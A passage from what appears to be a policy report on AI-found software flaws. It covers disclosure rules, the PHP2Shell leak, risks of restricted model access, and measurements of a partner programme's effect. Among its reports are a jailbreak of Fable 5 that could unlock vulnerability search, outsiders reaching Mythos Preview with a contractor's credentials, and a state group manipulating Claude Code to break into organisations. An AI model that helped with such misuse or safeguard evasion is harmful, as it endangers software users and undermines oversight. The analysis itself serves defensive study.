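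This argument is convincing for a company with paid engineers, but less so for a volunteer with a backlog, because a deadline doesn't give them more time to write patches. For an unpatched flaw in a volunteer's project, Anthropic could publish a warning and a workaround after 30 days and withhold the technical details until there is a patch. Anthropic's wording allows this. If there is no workaround, the warning would help users less, but they could still take an exposed system offline.

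### Other finders' rules and the law

Since 2021, Project Zero, Google's team of human researchers, has given vendors 90 days to release a patch. If they meet the deadline, it generally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In 2025 the team began a trial in which it names the affected vendor and product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Companies that use the product then know to expect a patch, but attackers also learn where to look.

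The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, compared with Anthropic's new 30-day limit for serious flaws. If a vendor misses the deadline, the Initiative may publish a limited advisory that includes protective measures. OpenAI's 2025 policy on flaws it finds in other people's software left the timing of disclosure open by default. This allows time for complicated repairs but gives slow vendors less reason to hurry.

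From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. These reports go confidentially to a national response team and ENISA rather than to the public. They aren't required for flaws that nobody is known to be exploiting, which include most of the partner programmes' findings.

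China's rules, in force since September 2021, cover unexploited flaws too. A company must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish details of a flaw before the company offers a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai could therefore warn a foreign maintainer about a flaw, but could not send the details to a foreign coordinator if the maintainer didn't answer.

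### PHP2Shell: the audits

A careful plan to withhold information about PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, failed publicly in October 2026. The first flaw arises when PHP runs out of memory halfway through a web request and then treats half-prepared data as valid. In the second, data left over from one request can point to memory that PHP has already freed, which a later request may then use. An attacker who exploited them could take over a server without a password. PHP's security team rated both flaws 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

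The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's development, had known about the underlying problem since an outside audit in 2024. Its security team feared the effects of a wrong fix and had many other duties, so work on the fix stalled and restarted for months, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026).

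The working attack came out of a partner programme. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet on 30 July, at the foundation's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* describes Patch the Planet as part of Daybreak. Calif's researcher Ryan Austin used GPT-5.6 Sol and reported the first flaw on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day.

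Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the same flaws independently. It found the first on 19 August and reported it five days later, according to OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026). Wiz used its own search tool with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these accounts credits Glasswing with the discovery, although the PHP team also used Claude Mythos to check reports and exploits.

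The developers took 71 days from Calif's first report to release a fix, because they had to make major changes to PHP's engine. Under Anthropic's 2027 rule, the deadline would have been 10 September, or 24 September with an extension, unless the company had made an exception for a complex repair. Publication on either date would have left most of the world's websites open to attack with no patch. But Wiz found the flaw independently only eight days after Calif's report, so others could also have found it while the details were secret. The case therefore supports arguments for both longer and shorter deadlines.

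### PHP2Shell: the leak and the emergency release

The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. Distributors and security companies received it early under an embargo, an agreement to keep information secret until a set time, so they could prepare. マイナビニュース's *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), a Japanese news report, relays the foundation's timeline of what followed.

At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began to spread online. One early post, on the forum Hacker News, came from a self-employed consultant who wanted to alert administrators. It gave no technical details and misstated the severity score. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant later apologised and explained that a contact, relying on what someone else had said, had wrongly told them there was no embargo.

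At 19:30 UTC the PHP project announced that it would release the fix a day early. About half an hour later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The company deleted the video, but copies spread. A researcher then posted what were supposedly the full details and two working demonstrations, according to iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026), though the outlet couldn't confirm that the demonstrations worked.

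The fix itself leaked next, when Chainguard published ready-to-run copies of PHP with the patch built in at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the new release time. The foundation accused the company of letting attackers study the patch while other users still had to wait for it. According to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*, Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, told Politico that attackers were already using the flaw, but others disputed this. Lorenc apologised, but said it was a grey area how much evidence is needed to justify breaking an embargo.

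Lorenc had some evidence for the claim. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) reports that Amazon later found a 17 October attempt to use PHP2Shell against one of its honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attackers. Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaw. The foundation's director said nobody had reported exploitation before the fix. Both accounts can be true, because an attempt on a decoy isn't a break-in, and Amazon was still checking whether the attack code would have worked on real systems.

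The PHP project released its patches at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Many organisations had already taken their sites offline or did so that day, so the leak harmed them even if nobody attacked them. These organisations included Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation, according to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell, and why did it force websites around the world* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis shut its public economic database, and Australia's signals agency took down the website that carried its security advice.

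In response, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for flaws that affect many products at once. Maintainers and researchers first build and test a fix, then give affected organisations a head start, involve governments and inform a wider group before release, and keep helping users afterwards. Who hears early depends on an organisation's protective role, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the information confidential, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). OpenAI is still asking maintainers and operators how to weigh the benefits of notifying more organisations against the risk of a leak.

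That danger grows quickly as more organisations are told. If each has a 1% chance of leaking (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 50 leaks is about 39%. It would help to give each group shorter notice, and to tell most of them how to protect themselves without giving them a working attack. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* defends the existing system of labels showing who else may see information, but concedes that the labels aren't legally binding. In the PHP case, at least some people who passed the news on never learned that a restriction applied.

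### PHP2Shell: the attacks afterwards

Attackers acted within minutes of the release. Cloudflare's chief executive reported thousands of attempts on its network in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by that night. Successful attacks were much rarer. Modern systems put a program's code and data in random places in memory, and most of the public attack programs couldn't reliably get past this protection, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026).

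In the following week CISA listed both flaws as exploited, and a researcher at the AI search company Perplexity recorded attackers running code on honeypots, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. The researcher had made these decoys easy to exploit, so they are evidence that the attack worked, but not of how often it succeeded elsewhere.

Attacks on real organisations followed. Check Point, which sells network security equipment, traced attacks on its gateways back to 30 October. The attackers installed backdoors and, in some cases, tools for destroying virtual servers. Other attackers broke into Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose control pages were reachable from the internet. By 19 November, suspected China-linked hackers had used PHP2Shell to breach a network affiliated with the US government, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch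 a break* (2026).

ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that, about three weeks after the release, some experts thought people had overstated the threat, since millions of attempts had led to only a handful of confirmed break-ins. They may have judged too soon, because companies often discover break-ins months later. The emergency response also prevented some attacks, but nobody can count how many.

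In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security company Hacktron tested whether AI could make the attack easier. It gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a realistic, isolated copy of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Two closed models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, managed it within hours, but none of the three open-weight models did. The test was small and covered only one target, but it offers one reason why mass attacks didn't follow, since criminals can't easily use closed models for this. As open-weight models improve, they may be able to adapt such exploits while many servers are still vulnerable. Syed and Khan (2026) point out in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that there is no good evidence that the actual attackers used AI.

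More than half of the exposed servers still lacked the patch in mid-November, according to figures from the scanning company Censys. Nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions the project no longer supported, and PHP 8.1 and older received no official fix. Some Linux distributors adapted the patch for old versions, but the owners of many other servers will have to upgrade or stay exposed.

### Claiming a finding without revealing it

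Some companies reveal a flaw early to be seen as first, a practice that Akamai and Fastly both criticised after PHP2Shell. A finder can instead publish a hash of the flaw's details, as Anthropic does in its public ledger. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but the finder can later use it to prove that it had the details by that date.

The company computes each hash with a public formula, SHA-3-512, from a document that contains the project's name, the flaw's location and description, and the steps to reproduce it. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the hash or to write a different document with the same hash.

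Anthropic (2026) reveals each finding in stages. Before the maintainer receives the report, the ledger shows only the hash and its date. Once the maintainer has the report, the ledger also shows the severity ratings, the status and the date of discovery. The project's name and the type of flaw stay hidden until the disclosure window closes. Outsiders can therefore see that serious flaws remain unfixed without learning where they are.

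The method works only if nobody can guess the document's exact text. If it contained just a project's name and a type of flaw, an attacker could hash every likely combination and look for a match. The detailed description and the steps to reproduce the flaw make that infeasible.

If the document that Anthropic later publishes matches its hash, it existed in exactly that form when the company published the hash. An outsider needs an independently dated copy of the ledger to confirm the date without trusting Anthropic. The match doesn't prove that the flaw is real, that a model found it or that nobody else found it earlier. Calif and Wiz could have used hashes to show when each had written up the PHP flaw, but not whether they had worked independently.

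A dishonest company could also publish hashes of many guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic makes this harder to hide by keeping every hash in the ledger, including those for withdrawn findings. But it can still withhold the document behind a withdrawn finding, and the ledger doesn't include flaws that the company never entered.

### What Glasswing partners may share

Until May 2026, confidentiality terms in Glasswing partners' agreements with Anthropic limited what they could say about their findings. Anthropic says partners had asked for these terms at the outset. It then changed them to let partners share findings with one another, other companies, governments, the media and the public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. The company denied that there had ever been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement.

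The change matters most when a partner finds a flaw in someone else's product. A bank that discovers a weakness in its supplier's software can warn the supplier and other banks without waiting for Anthropic to pass the message on. Routing thousands of findings through one company could have caused serious delays.

But although the partners may now share details, they don't have to publish them. Anthropic's deadlines cover flaws that Anthropic itself discovers, so partners can set their own timetable for the flaws they find. A partner that quietly fixes its own product may never publish the details.

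## Managing the risks of concentrated access

A partner programme limits a strong model, and knowledge of the unpatched flaws it finds, to relatively few organisations, which keeps both away from most criminals. But one careless contractor or one government order can affect every partner at once, and everyone outside the programme has to trust the company that runs it.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

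Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly for two weeks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group also had to guess where Anthropic hosted the model, and did so using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

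Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the group almost certainly had access. Its anonymous source said the members had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, but that is harder to verify. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity reached beyond the contractor's systems. There seems to be no public account of what the investigation found or when the access ended.

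The weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, not a Glasswing partner. Anthropic's current requirements for its highest tier, such as replacing API keys every seven days, would have helped only if its contractors had to follow them too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three more incidents involving a contractor in the summer, in which a misconfigured test environment at an outside evaluator let Claude models reach real computer systems.

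David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". Glasswing had only about 40 member companies by his count, but thousands of their employees probably had access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, since a random online forum had. That is a guess, but it would be unwise to plan as if he were wrong.

Limiting the number of users only partly reduces the risk of stolen access. Anthropic allows each organisation in Specialized Access up to 25 users. If 200 organisations each used the full allowance, Anthropic and its partners would have 5,000 accounts to protect, and a thief could gain access by compromising any one of them.

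Stolen access is still much less serious than a stolen model. The forum's members used Mythos Preview on computers that Anthropic or its contractor controlled, so someone could in principle see their requests and lock them out. A thief who copied the model's parameters could run it anywhere without monitoring, and Anthropic could never take it back. This is a good reason to let partners use a model remotely instead of giving them a copy.

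People with valid accounts can also misuse a model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, which summarises the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering, describes a September 2025 case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded at a few. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that attackers may get around its safeguards, that staff may switch them off by accident, and that checks on customers vary by sales channel.

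Monitoring can catch some of this, but many customers don't want a supplier to keep records of their unpatched code. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. That should make monitoring acceptable to more partners, but the automated checks have to recognise misuse when it happens, because investigators may have no conversation to read afterwards.

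There is little evidence yet that any of these measures works. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for access controls on models as weak, because developers have introduced identity checks but nobody has measured their effect on misuse. That effect would be hard to measure because there is no record of the attacks that the checks prevent.

### The store of unpatched flaws

By 2 November Anthropic had reported 4,458 flaws for which it knew of no patch. Its outside review firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than it went on to report, although some of those were already known or unlikely ever to be fixed. A much larger number of candidates had not been checked. The total number of unreported candidates rose 53%, from 21,423 in May to 32,879 in November.

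An intruder who copied this collection would skip the slowest part of an attacker's work. The documents behind Anthropic's public ledger give each flaw's location and the steps to reproduce it, and some findings come with a working exploit. The intruder could sort the list by severity and pick out flaws in the programs that a chosen target runs. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so defenders have to deal with the whole list. False alarms would waste little of the intruder's time, because the firms judged 94% of the candidates they reviewed to be real.

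Intruders could steal findings from organisations other than Anthropic. The six triage firms see the findings they check, and maintainers hold the reports sent to them, such as the 45 that curl received by email. Partners also have their own findings. Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within the first weeks of Glasswing. Spreading the findings over many organisations limits what an intruder can take from any one, but gives intruders more targets.

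The hashes in the public ledger don't protect the documents behind them. There seems to be no public description of who at Anthropic can open those documents, how the company encrypts them or how long it keeps exploits. The prospectus warns more generally that states or insiders could reach the company's proprietary data, that spies could apply for jobs under false identities, and that someone could pressure employees to share secrets, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A state would probably value a list of unpatched flaws at least as much as the company's finances.

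Anthropic has good reason not to publish the details of its defences, but it could ask an outside auditor to confirm that basic protections are in place. Encrypting each project's findings with a separate key would prevent one stolen key from exposing them all, and requiring two people to approve a bulk export would make it harder for an insider to steal them. Once a maintainer has reproduced a flaw, Anthropic could delete its own copy of the exploit. It should also promise to warn maintainers quickly if someone steals the findings, because a flaw that could reasonably have waited three months for a patch becomes urgent once a criminal has the details.

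The most effective way to protect unreported candidate vulnerabilities from theft is to store fewer of them. A candidate helps no one defend their software until somebody reviews it, and until then it could be stolen. Anthropic could argue that it has to search widely to find the worst flaws, which it reports first. That justifies keeping candidates that look serious, but it is a weaker reason to store thousands of minor ones that reviewers won't reach for years. The price of running Anthropic's models has been falling, so searching again later may cost less than guarding the old results.

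### Organisations that go without

Chinese and Russian companies could not join Glasswing at any point. Mosk notes that this rule is older than the programme. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it also barred companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. The rule excludes Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky, among others. The exclusion can also leave people exposed in countries that Anthropic does serve, since a hospital in Spain, for example, may well use Lenovo laptops.

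The case for the rule is that a developer can't hold a partner to its promises if the partner's government can override them. Under China's two-day reporting requirement, for example, the industry ministry often learns of a flaw long before there is a patch. A government could also press a company to use the model against other people's software. Anthropic would be unlikely to notice the pressure and couldn't be confident of enforcing its terms in any court.

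Excluded companies still get some benefit. When Glasswing leads to a patch in the Linux kernel, Huawei can install it like anyone else. A researcher in another country can search a Chinese product for flaws and, as Mosk points out, publish them through an independent issuer of CVE numbers even if the vendor doesn't cooperate. Chinese companies also have domestic models. The best were far behind Mythos Preview in June, but GLM 5.3 had nearly caught up on one important test by August.

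Independent researchers were outside the programme too. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams with at least one credited vulnerability in 2024. Many earn bounties by searching large vendors' products for flaws, and from April they were competing with those vendors' own staff, who had a better model. Many turned to other companies' code, which may have helped the customers of vendors that Glasswing had not reached.

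Small vendors have fewer ways to make up for the lack of access. The patient-record company can't rely on its customers to search its code, because they don't have the code. Business customers could not run scans with Mythos 5 until four and a half months after Glasswing launched. Anthropic says it had to develop safeguards first. A new programme could build this kind of scanning service from the start, so that small companies don't have to wait until the large ones have finished.

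### Nineteen days without Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). It took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

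The government was worried about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a way to get past the model's safeguards. The public model blocks much security work, but the reported method could have let users search for vulnerabilities anyway. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm describes the order as the first known order of its kind under US export controls.

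Anthropic complied but objected to the process. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent way to do so. It also argued that a general standard of withdrawing products over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. That may be an exaggeration, but the complaint about the process is reasonable, because companies that plan their security work around a model need to know what could cause it to be withdrawn.

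The order affected Glasswing's members unequally. Some early members kept Mythos Preview, the older model, and Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos both confirmed that they had. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. ENISA can't have used the model much, because on 2 June, ten days before the order, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (Insurance Journal, 2026) still reported that the agency would receive it.

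Access came back in stages. In late June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, but at first only selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government before extending access to Glasswing's other members, both American and foreign, so some partners must have waited longer than the 19 days.

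Nineteen days is about a tenth of a six-month head start. Partners probably lost less than that in practice, because they could keep checking and patching the vulnerabilities they had already found, and most had plenty of them. The damage to trust may last longer, because a European agency learned that it could lose a defensive tool overnight over a dispute between an American company and its government.

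Suspending Mythos 5 also did little to address the Fable 5 jailbreak. Approved Glasswing members already had permission to search for vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak that unlocked this ability would have given them nothing new. The government may have had separate concerns about foreign access to Mythos 5, but an exemption for vetted defenders would still have limited the harm while the two sides dealt with the jailbreak.

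A contract with a second American developer gives only partial protection. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Anthropic's prospectus warns that restrictions like those in June could return, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also lists earlier clashes with the government, including a presidential order in February telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

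Partners can prepare for another interruption with modest effort. A harness that works with several models, as Cloudflare's does, lets a team switch in a day or so instead of starting again. An open-weight model on the team's own computers will be weaker, but nobody can withdraw it. Partners should also keep their findings, tests and draft patches in their own systems. The developer should agree with partners in advance what happens if a government restricts a model, including which older version they can fall back on.

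### The developer as judge of its own programme

Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it chooses who gets its model, counts the flaws they find and benefits commercially from a high count. Finding many serious flaws makes the model look powerful, and limiting access to a few famous partners makes it look desirable. The company announced Glasswing's expansion on 2 June, the day after it said it had filed confidentially to go public and shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", though OpenAI sells a competing model and has the same conflict.

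The security writer Bruce Schneier made the case more sharply a week after the expansion. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and thought there was "something fishy" about data that outsiders could not verify.

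Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to Schneier directly, but its publications answer parts of the criticism. The company agrees that few flaws had been patched and says this is because checking, reporting and repairing flaws now take longer than finding them. Since then, the number of known patches has risen from 97 to 629 while the backlog has grown even faster, which supports this explanation. There would also have been few patches if most of the findings were worthless, but the outside firms' reviews make that unlikely.

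Anthropic can't publish the details of unpatched flaws without endangering the people who use the software. It does publish a ledger with hashes, a definition of its true positive rate and a comparison of severity ratings. These give outsiders some evidence, but not enough to recalculate its main figures. The gap between the 629 patches on the dashboard and the 217 fixes in the ledger is unexplained. Schneier was right to be suspicious of such gaps, even if poor record-keeping is the most likely cause.

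Schneier gave no evidence for his claim that Mythos was no better than other models. As a reader pointed out under the post, he could hardly be sure if the data were as incomplete as he said. Independent tests, which the next part compares, suggest he was wrong about exploits but may have been partly right about finding flaws.

Outsiders can reduce the conflict without taking over the programme. Government institutes can test the models, as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do. OpenAI says it gave both institutes GPT-5.4-Cyber for this purpose. Economists such as Mosk can count published flaws without relying on the developer's totals. Nobody outside the companies yet has a say in who gets access. A developer could at least publish how many organisations applied, how many it accepted, and their size, sector and country.

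### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Mosk collects the independent tests from the first half of 2026. In the UK institute's exercises, a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. The institute also built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. CAISI used ExploitBench, which measures the share of attack goals a model achieves when it builds exploits for known flaws. Academic researchers ran a similar test with 898 real vulnerabilities.

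| Test | Mythos Preview | Models for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exercises (UK institute) | 73% solved | No model could solve them a year earlier |
| Simulated company network (UK institute) | 22 of 32 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 |
| ExploitBench (CAISI) | 57.2 | GPT-5.5: 40.7; Claude Opus 4.8: 38.1; GLM-5.2: 21.4 |
| Exploits for 898 real flaws (academic) | 157 | GPT-5.5: 120 |

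Mythos Preview outperformed the other models, but the size of its lead varied. It scored 41% higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and built 31% more exploits in the academic test. Its ExploitBench score was almost three times that of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. It completed the entire simulated attack in three of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would have been a harder target.

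These tests mostly measure how well a model attacks. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and some evidence supports the claim that cheaper models find the same ones. Cloudflare found many of the same bugs with other leading models, though usually without a complete exploit. Lbath and colleagues report that a security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial tool that anyone can sign up for. In October, 94.5% of the reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, produced on one company's code proved true.

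However, high accuracy doesn't prove that these systems find the same flaws, because a tool can be right about nearly everything it reports and still miss the worst vulnerability in the program. At wolfSSL, Mythos Preview caught a critical flaw that Claude Opus and other models had missed. That is a single case, and another run with a public model might have found the flaw. Settling the question would require running restricted and public models on the same real code in the same harness and comparing the flaws they find. No published test seems to have done this.

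The present evidence suggests that restricting Mythos Preview withheld an ability to build exploits more than an ability to find flaws. This works fairly well for defenders, because a vendor with a public model could still find and fix many of its own flaws without building exploits, while criminals need an exploit before they can use a flaw. It works less well for independent researchers, who often need an exploit to convince a sceptical maintainer.

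### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Later estimates differ because they measure different things.

| What the estimate covers | Length |
|---|---|
| From partners' access to Mythos Preview to the release of GLM 5.3 | 4 months |
| GLM 5.3 behind the best US models, according to CAISI | About 4 months |
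| Open-weight behind closed models in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI in October | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models on twelve security benchmarks, according to Lbath and colleagues | About 8 months |
| From the first expert-level automated search of real software to the first with an open-weight model | Up to 14 months |

The first row is the most worrying for defenders. In Anthropic's own comparison on browser flaws, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The lag in the last row is much longer because it depends on when somebody documented a result on real software, which can happen months after a capable model comes out. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper limit.

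For most kinds of work, the lead was therefore probably between four and eight months. Four months is barely enough for repairs that depend on someone else. Vendors typically take 96 to 119 days to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative, so with a four-month lead, a partner would have had to report a flaw within the first 24 days at best for a typical patch to arrive in time. The organisations Anthropic invited in June had no more than three months before GLM 5.3 came out, and some of them lost part of that time to the export order.

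Each new model gives defenders a new head start. Someone who downloads GLM 5.3 today has roughly the capability that Glasswing's first members had in April, but partners now use Mythos 5.2. The newer model may find flaws that the older one missed, and defenders again have a few months to repair those before attackers get a similar model. But if the flaws that Mythos Preview found in the spring are still unpatched, an attacker with a free model now has a fair chance of exploiting them.

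Attackers may have been slow to use capable models even when they had them. In one demonstration, GLM 5.3 built attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each came out. Attackers have also used AI agents in real incidents, but Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to such agents. They think public records fit two explanations. Defenders may have dealt with more flaws, and more severe ones, at the same pace as before, or attackers may not yet use such models on a large scale or in ways that the records capture. If attackers have been slow, partners had more time in practice than the comparison of models suggests.

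### Narrow release or broad verified access

To explain its narrow release, Anthropic wrote in June that safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities did not exist, at Anthropic or, to its knowledge, anywhere else. Such safeguards have to stop attackers without stopping defenders who ask for nearly the same thing. Until they exist, the developer can reduce the danger by restricting who uses the model, and can give it first to companies whose repairs protect the most people. Anthropic says this gives defenders time before similar models reach malicious actors.

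Some customers of such programmes agree with limiting access. Mike Britton, chief information officer of the security company Abnormal AI, called a controlled rollout to vetted US organisations "the right model", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. He added that the access controls have to be applied with discipline over time, which becomes harder as a programme grows.

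OpenAI believes advanced abilities should reach defenders broadly because so many people need protection, with more access for those who accept more checks. Many organisations have no security team on duty when somebody publishes a flaw on a Friday night, and they may depend on software from a project that no AI developer would think to select as a partner. A broad programme also lets the developer see how different kinds of defenders use the model, so it can improve the safeguards faster.

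The two companies disagree less about this than they did in April. Anthropic never thought that 200 organisations were enough, and OpenAI keeps its least restricted models for a small vetted group. Their remaining disagreement is about timing, and it depends on two things that nobody has measured well. One is how many attackers would get past identity checks and how much harm they would do before the developer noticed. The other is how many important flaws the excluded defenders would have found and repaired.

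The harm done by admitting attackers or delaying honest defenders depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. If attackers will have a similar model in four months whatever the developer does, an identity check that lets some of them through gives them access at most four months early. Delaying honest defenders takes away much of the only period in which they could have been ahead. A strict programme therefore makes most sense in the first weeks, when a few vendors can repair the most widely used software and no one else has a comparable model.

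Anthropic kept access to Mythos narrow for somewhat longer than that. It added Mythos to its verification programme only in October, although anyone, including criminals, could download GLM 5.3 from August. For those weeks the restriction held back independent researchers more than it held back attackers, although the researchers could use GLM 5.3 too. A programme could avoid this problem by announcing in advance when it will widen access. For example, it might admit verified individuals after three months or once an open-weight model comes close to the restricted one on an independent test, whichever happens first.

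## Measuring whether a programme improved security

How long a developer should restrict a model to a few partners depends partly on what those partners achieve with it. The number of flaws they find is a poor measure of that, because nobody knows how many flaws any large program contains. If a partner finds 500 vulnerabilities in its web browser, attackers have few left to find if the browser contained 600, but almost as many as before if it contained 50,000.

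Attackers are also known to have used only about 1% of the flaws published since January 2024 within three months of their publication, according to data that Mosk collected. Finding a flaw early prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it, and no database records which attacks were prevented.

### Thirteen firms with the model and 267 without it

Mosk's November 2026 study is the most thorough attempt so far to measure what Glasswing changed. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

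The 13 firms with access to Mythos Preview each published an average of 29 flaws a month in the six months before the launch and 116 in the six months after, about four times as many. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so Mosk compared them with 267 Chinese firms that did not have the model. Over the same months, the Chinese firms' combined total rose 23%, from 157 flaws a month to 193. Relative to that total, the Glasswing firms' total rose by a factor of about 3.2 (3.96 divided by 1.23).

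The 13 firms are Glasswing's eleven named launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The Chinese group is 27 well-known technology firms, such as Huawei and Lenovo, and 240 smaller vendors. The Chinese firms are a useful comparison because Anthropic's rules excluded all of them for the whole period, from October 2025 to September 2026.

Mosk's main estimate is lower than the simple division suggests because it describes a typical firm's growth, not the group's total. It comes from this equation, fitted to every firm and month:

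log(1 + flaws published) = firm's usual level + effect of the month + β × access + error

"Access" is 1 in months when a firm had Mythos Preview and 0 otherwise. The best-fit value of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, access was associated with a rise of about 120%, or 36 extra flaws a month for a firm that started at the average level.

The logarithm keeps the largest firms from dominating the result. Google's monthly average rose from 70 before the launch to 671 between June and September, and Microsoft's rose from 100 to 592. The averages for the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike hardly changed, and JPMorganChase published no flaws. When Mosk used a method that gives the large firms more weight, the estimated rise was 211%.

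With so few firms, one unusual firm could distort the result, so Mosk repeated the calculation 13 times, leaving out a different firm each time. The estimated rise stayed between 100% and 139%. Mosk also repeated it as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect. This is reassuring because a faulty method might well have found one.

The method still assumes that, without Glasswing, the number of published flaws would have grown at the same rate in both groups. Nobody can test that directly, and the groups are quite different. Five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the Chinese flaws. Chinese firms also publish under stricter state rules. If the government had told them to hold flaws back after April, the gap would have widened for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk looked for signs of this and found none. The Chinese vendors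 published more of their own flaws after the launch, and independent bodies published about the same share as before. But this check can't detect flaws that never reached a public database.

### What the 120% includes

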